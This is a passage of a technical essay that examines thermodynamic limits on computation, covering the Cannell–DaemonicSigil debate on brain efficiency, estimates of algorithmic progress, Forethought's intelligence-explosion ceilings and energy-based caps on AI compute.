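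Cannell argued for a much smaller gap based on the energy that reliable bits require, the precision of synapses and the losses in wires. DaemonicSigil (2023) answered all three arguments in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

### Reliable bits

Cannell wrote that kT ln 2 applies only if an operation takes infinitely long or fails half the time, and that a useful bit needs between 0.1 and 1 eV. The higher figure is about 50 times kT ln 2. DaemonicSigil replied that the energy Cannell described represents the bit, and that physics does not require a machine to lose it when the bit changes. Cannell answered that every conventional computer does lose it.

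Cannell's remark that a reset at kT ln 2 fails half the time is wrong. It comes from the barrier formula, which gives a 50% chance of an unwanted flip when the barrier is kT ln 2 high but does not give the heat released. A reset that fails half the time leaves a random bit as random as before, so its minimum heat is zero. If the reset fails once in a hundred times, the bit keeps 0.08 bits of entropy, and the minimum is 0.92 kT ln 2. Only a perfect reset has a minimum of the full kT ln 2, so going from a 1% failure rate to near-perfect reliability raises the minimum by less than a tenth.

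He is right that reaching kT ln 2 exactly takes unlimited time, but Barros and colleagues showed experimentally that getting within 1% of it does not.

The two sides ended up fairly close on this point. DaemonicSigil agreed that a bit takes about 1 eV with present technology, which loses all of the bit's energy, but Cannell still denied that even an advanced machine could reliably erase bits for close to kT ln 2.

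### Analogue synapses

According to Cannell, a synapse does roughly what one connection does in an artificial neural network, which is to multiply a signal by a stored weight and add the result to a total. It does this with an analogue quantity, the number of charged particles that flow through the membrane. This number fluctuates at random, so a precise result requires many particles.

Cannell's formula for the precision subtracts the entropy of the noise from the most information the signal could carry. For 100,000 particles, each with an error probability of 0.06, the signal could carry log2(100,000) = 16.6 bits. The noise has an entropy of 8.3 bits, which leaves 8.3 bits of precision. Each additional bit takes four times as many particles. At 0.1 eV or a little less per particle, an 8-bit multiplication needs several thousand eV, and DaemonicSigil gives Cannell's estimate as 6,000 eV.

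DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply in this way. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing all of them at 0.02 eV each takes 0.32 eV. If the randomness of the analogue signal were useful, the energy required could be even lower, because a machine can absorb heat while taking random bits from its surroundings.

These two figures for the same multiplication differ by a factor of 19,000, and how efficient the brain looks depends largely on which one is used. In one comment, Cannell used a figure of about 10^15 synaptic operations per second. If the brain uses 10 watts for them, each takes 10^-14 joules, or about 62,000 eV.

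| What one synaptic operation is compared with | Energy (eV) | Brain's energy ÷ this |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erasure at 310 K | 0.0185 | 3.4 million |
| Eight bit erasures at 310 K | 0.15 | 420,000 |
| DaemonicSigil's digital multiplication | 0.32 | 200,000 |
| Digital multiplier with 3,000 transistors, 1 eV each | 3,000 | 21 |
| Cannell's analogue multiplication | 6,000 | 10 |

The 3,000 transistors come from a published figure for an 8-bit multiplier, which Carlsmith cites, and the row counts all of them as switching. The gap in the second row happens to be close to Yudkowsky's half a million, although he got his figure from the ions that neurons pump. The last row gives Cannell's one order of magnitude. Anyone who quotes one of these ratios has to say which machine they are comparing the brain with.

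The last two rows also show why Cannell thought the analogue design reasonable. At 8 bits, a synapse needs about as much energy as a digital circuit built from reliable irreversible switches, and he noted that digital multipliers start to outperform analogue ones at about this precision. This is a good defence of the synapse's engineering, but it does not show that the brain is any closer to the thermodynamic limit.

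Yudkowsky replied that nothing in Cannell's list of tasks for a synapse explained why it had to pump 10,000 molecules in and out. Cannell answered that a synapse must store a weight, multiply by it and update it, and that artificial networks need about 8 bits for the stored weights. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because synapses in one brain region averaged about 5 bits of precision in the measurements Cannell cites. A 5-bit synapse would need only 1/64 as many particles as an 8-bit one. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the few precise ones account for most of the energy.

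The physics supports Cannell on one point. He argued that a machine a million times as efficient as the brain would have to do the brain's 10^15 operations per second on 10^-5 watts, which he considered impossible without reversible computing. That leaves 10^-20 joules per operation, enough to erase only 3.4 bits. A machine that discards 8 bits in each operation therefore can't be a million times as efficient, however good its hardware is.

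### Wires

To estimate the energy used by wires, Cannell divided each wire into tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. He assumed that every bit loses at least one bit energy in each tile it passes through. A bit energy of 1 eV gives about 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre of wire, and 0.1 eV gives about 10^-14. The higher figure fits real chips well.

He then applied the rule to the brain. At an average of 10 bits per second, its wiring would need about 1 watt for reliable signals or 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. This implies a total length of about a million kilometres. He estimated another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. The brain's budget is about 10 watts, so these estimates put it within roughly one order of magnitude of its limit.

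Thermodynamics sets no such minimum for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil's example was a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already accepted that light and superconductors can transmit bits with much smaller losses. He considered light impractical for the short connections on a chip because its wavelength is too long, and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. These were engineering objections, and DaemonicSigil answered the second by pointing out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

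The tile rule also fails for ordinary copper. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a commenter called spxtr worked out a detailed example of a commercial coaxial cable that would violate the rule. Another participant, Ege Erdil, had suggested calculating the heat loss of a cable.

An example with different numbers shows why a cable can do this. Even at 0.1 eV per nanometre, sending a bit through 100 metres of cable would have to release 1.6 × 10^-9 joules, or 1.6 watts at a billion bits per second. If the transmitter puts one milliwatt into a thick cable that loses 60% of it, the cable releases 0.6 milliwatts, about 2,700 times less than the rule requires. The remaining 0.4 milliwatts is still about 100 million times the thermal noise in a one-gigahertz band, so the receiver can easily read the signal.

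A coaxial cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, but Cannell's rule does not set a limit for nanometre-scale wires either. The loss in a chip wire grows with the square of the voltage, whereas Cannell's figures grow only in proportion to it. With Miller's capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, a millimetre of wire at 0.1 volts loses about 5 × 10^-16 joules per random bit, a twentieth of Cannell's lower figure. Thermal noise on such a wire is only about 0.14 millivolts, too little to rule out signalling at 0.1 volts. Transistor leakage keeps designers from using so low a voltage, so the rule's good fit with real chips at 1 volt reflects current designs.

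### How the dispute ended

Cannell's main defence was that he had meant conventional irreversible computers, and *Brain Efficiency* does say so in several places. When a commenter objected that he often left out this restriction, he agreed that he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". DaemonicSigil accepted that the original article had stated its scope, but still thought Cannell should have repeated it when he used the article to attack Yudkowsky.

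Cannell also argued that Yudkowsky's figure of half a million was wrong if it referred to conventional computers, and that if it referred to reversible ones, the two of them agreed about the brain. His argument leaves out a third kind of machine, which discards its inputs after every operation but loses only kT ln 2 per erased bit. No one has built a practical computer like that, but it is physically possible, and according to the table above it would be 420,000 times as efficient as the brain.

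The prize was meant to reward entries that deepened the debate, whichever side they supported, and it did not settle who was right. The contest drew more than a hundred comments, and Steven Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Erdil each won $150. Cannell put up part of the money. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, had begun as a strong sympathiser and had given a talk on Cannell's views. By the end he was much more sceptical, and thought the tile model was probably invalid and needed peer review at the very least. He still valued Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers.

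A commenter on the award post raised a more basic problem with any comparison between the brain and a chip. FLOP/s is exactly defined by observable output, the number of sums or products of pairs of numbers that a machine returns each second. Synaptic operations are events inside the brain, and no particular output corresponds to a given number of them. Carlsmith notes that the brain does perform a FLOP when someone multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head. If that takes five minutes at 20 watts, the brain achieves 1.7 × 10^-4 FLOP/J. Ma and Guo's estimate of the brain's computing power implies 3 × 10^17 FLOP/J, about 21 orders of magnitude more.

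## Going from a limit on operations to a limit on AI

A ceiling in FLOP/J is a limit on arithmetic. To get from there to a limit on AI, an author also needs an energy supply and the number of operations that a task takes:

number of tasks ≤ FLOP/J × energy supply ÷ FLOP per task

The result is a lasting cap only if the energy supply and the operations per task stay the same. Even then, it limits only how many tasks AI systems can do. Limiting how capable they can become requires a further premise about how ability depends on operations, and that relation must be known. Cannell's inference from the brain's efficiency to slow AI progress depends on the same premises.

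### Whether the premises hold

A phone with one battery or a data centre with a given grid connection has a fixed energy supply, but an industry can build more power stations over decades. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats the growth of AI as a heat problem and claims that more computation inevitably means more energy and more heat. That is true only if the energy per operation stays the same, and the paper puts real waste heat orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound, which leaves room for improvement. A limit on how much heat the planet can tolerate would apply to all energy use, and kT ln 2 would not affect it until hardware came near the bound.

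A trained network does roughly the same arithmetic for every token, so the number of operations per task is fixed for a given model, but not for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for the same capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Better data accounts for some of this, so Epoch AI considers the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

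The estimates differ widely. The last column of the table shows how long a 10^7-fold gain would take at each rate. That is roughly the gap between an H100 and Landauer's bound for a machine that discards its inputs.

| Estimate | Times less compute each year | Range | Years to gain 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs of open models | 3 | not given | 15 |
| Training compute, all models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 9 |
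| Training compute, frontier models | 9 | 3 to 40 | 7 |
| Training compute, catching up with earlier models | 60 | not given | 4 |

The lowest figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which divides the fall in the price of running open models by the fall in hardware prices. The middle two come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), whose range for all models starts at 1, which would mean no progress. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an organisation that works on the dangers of AI. For each capability level, the analysis follows the models that reached it with the least training compute so far, then averages the trends using subjective weights. In the LessWrong discussion of the estimate, its author prefers the median to the mean because outliers affect it less, and acknowledges that many proprietary models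 are missing. With some of the outlying models removed, the gain at three capability levels was still 16 to 26 times a year.

Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times between six and eight months: the threefold figure for running costs, an Epoch AI figure for training compute, and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The first two do not confirm each other, because one measures the cost of running models and the other measures the compute needed to train them.

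The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares LSTMs, an older type of language model, with the Transformers that replaced them. At the performance level of a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, the innovations it tested cut the compute needed by a combined factor of 7.9. When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to an early Transformer alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A few such changes account for most of the measured gains, so a smooth trend may be a poor guide to the next decade.

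Even a slow rate of improvement matters. The same paper cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or 2.7 times a year, and compares it with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law. A forecast that holds the operations per task constant therefore leaves out the larger of the two improvements.

The relation between operations and ability is the weakest premise. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. With its central values, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability, while better software adds about 0.3 units a year with no extra compute. In this model, a permanent cap on training compute would slow progress but not stop it while software kept improving. The units summarise benchmark scores and hide differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6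 Astra ranks first on Epoch's general capability index and in mathematics, but not in software engineering.

Forecasters have tried to use the brain to estimate how many operations human-level AI requires. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three started from the number of operations the brain performs per second. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra instead used the compute needed to train a brain and added an allowance for better algorithms. A limit on operations does not show which of these quantities determines ability.

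### Forethought's estimate

The March 2025 note by Forethought, which supplied the count of 10 erasures per operation discussed earlier, is the most complete attempt to combine chips, software and energy. It covers the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving their own software, designing better chips or building more of them. Forethought estimates how far each kind of improvement could go before reaching a physical limit, measured in effective compute, which counts a gain in software as if it were extra operations.

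| Step | Forethought's figure | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Bit erasures per joule | 3 × 10^20 | Sound; the value at 300 K is 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Erasures per 8-bit FLOP | 10 | Right size if the machine discards its inputs; entropy gives about 6 |
| Ceiling | 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J | Follows from the two figures above |
| Present chips | 10^13 FLOP/J | Too high for 8-bit arithmetic in early 2025, about right now |
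| Room for better chips | 6.5 orders of magnitude, then 6 | Correct division, followed by rounding down |
| Part of this within CMOS | about 2 orders | Depends on one uncertain engineering estimate |
| Room for better software | about 12 orders | Very rough; the range is 9 to 15 |
| Room for more energy on Earth | about 5 orders | Rough; its own factors give 5.5 |
| Room for more energy using the whole Sun | about 14 orders | A physical possibility, not a forecast |

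The ceiling is for 8-bit numbers, but the figure of 10^13 FLOP/J for present chips was closer to what NVIDIA's Blackwell achieved with 4-bit numbers (8.3 × 10^12) than with 8-bit numbers (4.2 × 10^12). An 8-bit comparison would have given a gap of 6.9 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. Rubin has since reached 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers, so the original 6.5 is a fair description of the gap in late 2026.

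A larger uncertainty is whether a machine has to discard its inputs at each operation. For the neural-network layer with 10,000 inputs and outputs, a machine that undid its intermediate results would have a ceiling at least 10,000 times higher. Forethought mentions that reversible computing could exceed its estimate, and calls its 10 erasures a ballpark figure for non-reversible machines.

The software figure starts from 10^24 FLOP for everything a human learns in a lifetime, which matches 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. Forethought projects that GPT-6 would need 10^29 FLOP, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 is as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were equally useful in both, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders because human learning is far from optimal. People spend little of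 their time studying, the data could be better, and evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

Almost every number in that calculation is disputable. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, would alone put the starting gap anywhere from three to seven orders of magnitude, instead of five. OpenAI has since named a real model GPT-6, but the name is not evidence that its training took 10^29 FLOP. The software range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude spans six orders, as much as the entire contribution Forethought assigns to chips.

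The energy figure is the product of two factors. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1–0.3%. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture by a factor of 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. Because the first factor concerns electricity and the second all energy, the product could be several times too high or too low. The second factor is also extreme, since people now use about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that would be roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

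Forethought adds these exponents to get totals for different kinds of intelligence explosion.

| Sources of improvement | Total (orders of magnitude) | Share from chips | Share from chips beyond CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Software and chip design | 18 | 33% | 22% |
| The same, with energy on Earth | 23 | 26% | 17% |
| The same, with the Sun's whole output | 32 | 19% | 13% |

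The last column shows the part that depends on hardware approaching Landauer's bound, which is four of the six orders. Without that hardware, the estimate with energy on Earth would fall from 23 orders to 19. Replacing 10 erasures per FLOP with the entropy-based count of 5.9 would add only 0.2 orders. Rounding changes the estimate more, since adding 12, 6.5 and 5.5 gives 24 orders instead of 23.

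Adding exponents also assumes that a software improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which the measurements of LSTMs and Transformers contradict. A total like 23 is a reasonable indication that physical limits are distant, but it can't be used to predict how capable the resulting systems would be. Forethought calls its work a "rough research note" and points out that progress could slow long before any of these limits.

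### The predicted AI winter

*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, the 2020 LessWrong post that prompted the PlayStation calculation, starts from the opposite premise, that the limit is close. It predicts an AI winter, a period in which progress and investment in AI fall off. The post calculates that a transistor in a 2020 chip used 1,175 times the Landauer minimum at each switch, and concludes that a computation costing $1,000 in energy could never cost less than about $1. Once chips reached the limit, AI could improve only through new algorithms or enormous projects. At the current pace, chips would reach it in about 20 years, or in 10 if wires and other losses raised the limit.

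The pace is reasonable. A factor of 1,175 in 20 years means doubling every two years, close to the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured later. The mistake is to apply a gap measured per transistor switch to the cost of a whole computation. This treats the number of switches per FLOP, about a million in the commenter's conversion, as fixed by physics. The author mentions near the end that designers could reduce this number if they accepted lower speed, but the $1 minimum does not account for that.

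In the post's own example, NVIDIA's V100 performs 7 trillion FLOP per second at 300 watts, or 2.3 × 10^10 FLOP/J. Each operation therefore uses 1.5 × 10^10 times kT ln 2. But a multiplication that discards its inputs must erase 26 bits with 32-bit numbers or 55 bits with 64-bit numbers, so the V100 uses between 3 × 10^8 and 6 × 10^8 times the Landauer minimum for that multiplication. Closing this gap at the same pace would take about 55 years instead of 20. The estimated ceiling for CMOS also happens to give a date near 2040, but it is not a Landauer limit.

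Energy was also a small part of the cost of training GPT-3. The author estimates that training it on V100s would cost $5 million at market prices, of which $350,000, or 7%, would be electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same assumptions imply a training run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the supposed limit of 1,175 times the V100's efficiency, a billion dollars of electricity would power about 10^30 FLOP, or more than three million GPT-3 runs. Energy costs could therefore cause an AI winter at that limit only if budgets were much smaller than a billion dollars.

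Commenters raised several of these problems:

- One doubted that a FLOP takes a million bit erasures. For the minimum that the operation requires, this doubt was correct.
- Another objected that algorithms were already improving alongside compute. A reply cited an OpenAI study that found a 44-fold gain in training efficiency on an image-recognition benchmark over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year.
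- A third expected AI simply to use more power. He put the consumption of US computers at about 10^10 watts and the sunlight falling on the country at 10^15 watts, which leaves a factor of up to 100,000.
- A fourth pointed to the falling price of solar power, especially for buyers who can do without electricity at night.

Progress since 2020 has mostly gone as the commenters expected. Rubin performs 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP/J with 4-bit numbers, about 800 times the post's figure for the V100, which is not for 4-bit numbers. By the post's reasoning, an 800-fold increase would nearly exhaust the possible gains. But much of the increase comes from smaller formats and specialised circuits, which reduce the switching each operation needs. Progress within a single format has been slower, as the comparison of the H100 with Rubin showed.

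Buyers have made up for slow efficiency gains by buying more chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. This growth shows that AI companies did not hold their spending or energy use constant, but it doesn't refute a prediction for 2030 or 2040.

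### Claims about inference and intelligence

Some authors apply kT ln 2 to thinking itself. *Information Physics of Intelligence*, a preprint from November 2025 by Jianfeng Xu and Zeyan Li, describes a system that answers questions by deriving them from stored facts. The derivation depth of an answer is the length of the shortest chain of inference steps that leads to it. Xu and Li state that an answer with depth D requires at least

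D × kT ln 2

of energy. In their account of related work, they say they "prove" that each inference step has this cost.

The proof is circular because it assumes that each step irreversibly erases about one bit. It then models a step as an operation that "commits or erases" at least one bit, and applies Landauer's bound to both cases. But committing a bit means writing it down, and writing a result into blank memory has no minimum heat output.

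Determining whether two random statements are both true is an AND operation, which loses 1.19 bits only if the system discards the inputs. The same applies to longer computations. If a question is chosen at random from 1,024 possibilities and its answer is 100 steps away, the formula gives a minimum of 100 kT ln 2. But the question contains only 10 bits, so a machine that undoes its intermediate steps and then discards the question needs at most 10 kT ln 2, plus at most another 10 kT ln 2 if it clears the answer separately.

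The same confusion affects an earlier result in the preprint, which assigns kT ln 2 to every bit that a system represents without loss. By the preprint's own definition, each physical state in such a system corresponds to at most one meaning, so the original can be recovered and Landauer's bound requires no heat.

Xu and Li accept in a remark that Bennett's reversible method could in principle avoid the dissipation by storing extra information. They object that this only moves the dissipation into storage, but Bennett's backward run answers most of that objection, as it does Wolpert's. Their numerical experiments cannot settle the question, because they built the dissipation per step into their simulations of storage strategies. The preprint also gives two values for its limit at a million bits, 2.87 × 10^-15 and about 10^-17, because the second calculation mistakenly leaves out the temperature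 of 300 K.

Derivation depth can still be useful without the physics. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (Qiu, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses it to decide which answers a system should store and which it should work out when needed. None of the paper's four listed contributions concerns energy.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) makes a related claim about any intelligent agent. It uses the same maximum as Gamal Eldin, power × time ÷ (kT ln 2), and warns of "thermal failure" if the Kolmogorov complexity of a change in the agent's world (the length of the shortest program that describes it) exceeds that maximum. But an agent can use a long description without erasing it, just as a neural network reuses its weights. Even if the formula were correct, one watt for one second would allow a description of 3.5 × 10^20 bits, or about 40 million terabytes. The correct quantity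 is the information that an update destroys, which *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* uses.

### Bits per joule with stated conditions

A more careful approach defines what it measures before it mentions a limit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures of efficiency:

learning efficiency = new information about the environment stored in the agent ÷ energy used

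control efficiency = information the agent's actions can pass to its later observations ÷ expected energy cost of the actions

The numerators are "epiplexity" for learning and "empowerment" for control. Epiplexity requires specifying which unknown features of the environment count. It is the number of bits about those features that the agent's state contains after an episode, beyond what its earlier state already held. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's choice of actions can convey to its observations a fixed time later, and the definition uses the mix of actions with the best ratio. An agent whose actions change nothing has zero empowerment.

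Landauer's bound gives both measures, learning and control, a scale of 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at 300 K. Takahashi and Hayashi derive this value for learning by assuming that the agent reuses its memory, that its entropy is the same at the end of a cycle as at the start, and that the energy account includes everything needed to prepare the memory. For control, they offer the value only as a plausible benchmark. They call these values yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

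They also show why the conditions are necessary. Suppose an agent receives a blank memory of n bits from outside and copies n random bits from its environment into it. The agent has learned n bits, and if it copies slowly enough, the heat released can be arbitrarily small, so the number of bits learned per joule has no upper limit. This calculation omits the energy used outside the agent to prepare the blank memory. The claim that learning always takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit is therefore false unless it specifies which steps are counted.

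Their worked example compares two versions of the Pythia language model, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 3 × 10^11 tokens. Nobody can list the true features of the environment that produces human text, so they use a substitute, the number of bits a model saves when it compresses a text. On a standard test, the smaller model needs 3.44 bits per token and the larger one 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate the training energy at 2.9 × 10^9 joules for the smaller model and 7.3 × 10^9 for the larger, assuming 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/J. This gives

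4.5 × 10^8 bits ÷ 4.4 × 10^9 joules ≈ 0.1 bits per joule

The result is proportional to the length of the test text, so it doesn't show that training is 3.5 × 10^21 times less efficient than physics allows. A text of 10^11 tokens would have given 10 bits per joule for the same two models. The saving would then be 4.5 × 10^10 bits, which can't be a count of what the model has stored, because a billion 16-bit weights can hold only 1.6 × 10^10 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi say the result depends on conventions, and it is useful for comparing models under the same conventions. They attribute the diminishing returns of larger training runs to algorithms and engineering losses, not to thermodynamics.

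### A cap for a one-gigawatt data centre

A defensible cap assumes a fixed power supply and specifies how many bits the machine erases per operation. A data centre drawing one gigawatt uses 3.15 × 10^16 joules in a year. If it releases all of this as heat into surroundings at 300 K, it can erase at most 1.1 × 10^37 bits. Dividing that number by the bits erased per operation gives the maximum number of operations for the year.

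| Assumption | FLOP/J | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin facility, 16-bit, at full rate | 1.6 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^30 |
| Landauer's bound, 64-bit (55 bits erased) | 6.3 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^35 |
| Landauer's bound, 32-bit (26 bits) | 1.3 × 10^19 | 4.2 × 10^35 |
| Landauer's bound, 16-bit products added in 32 bits (18 bits on average) | 1.9 × 10^19 | 6.1 × 10^35 |
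| Landauer's bound, bfloat16 (9.9 bits) | 3.5 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^36 |
| Landauer's bound, 8-bit (5.9 bits) | 5.9 × 10^19 | 1.9 × 10^36 |

For hardware that discards both inputs of every operation, the cap is therefore between 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^36 FLOP a year, depending on the number format. This assumes that numbers have the typical spread described earlier and that all the energy goes into erasing bits. If only 40% of the power reached the processors, as in the data centres Epoch AI describes, every cap would fall by a factor of 2.5. If each gate separately discarded its inputs, the hardware would erase about 68 bits per bfloat16 operation, lowering the bfloat16 cap to 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP a year.

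For a fixed model, the limit on operations also limits how much an AI system can produce. If the model needs 10^11 bfloat16 operations per token, the data centre can generate at most 10^25 tokens a year. The Rubin facility, running at its full rate, would generate 5 × 10^17. A model that gave equally good answers with a tenth of the operations would raise both numbers tenfold.

The cap allows about ten million training runs a year of the size Forethought projected for GPT-6. The Rubin facility would need two years for one such run, even at its full rate. If the hardware could undo its intermediate results, the count for the 10,000-by-10,000 layer would raise the cap to at least 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The energy lost in each step would then set a much lower limit than erasure.
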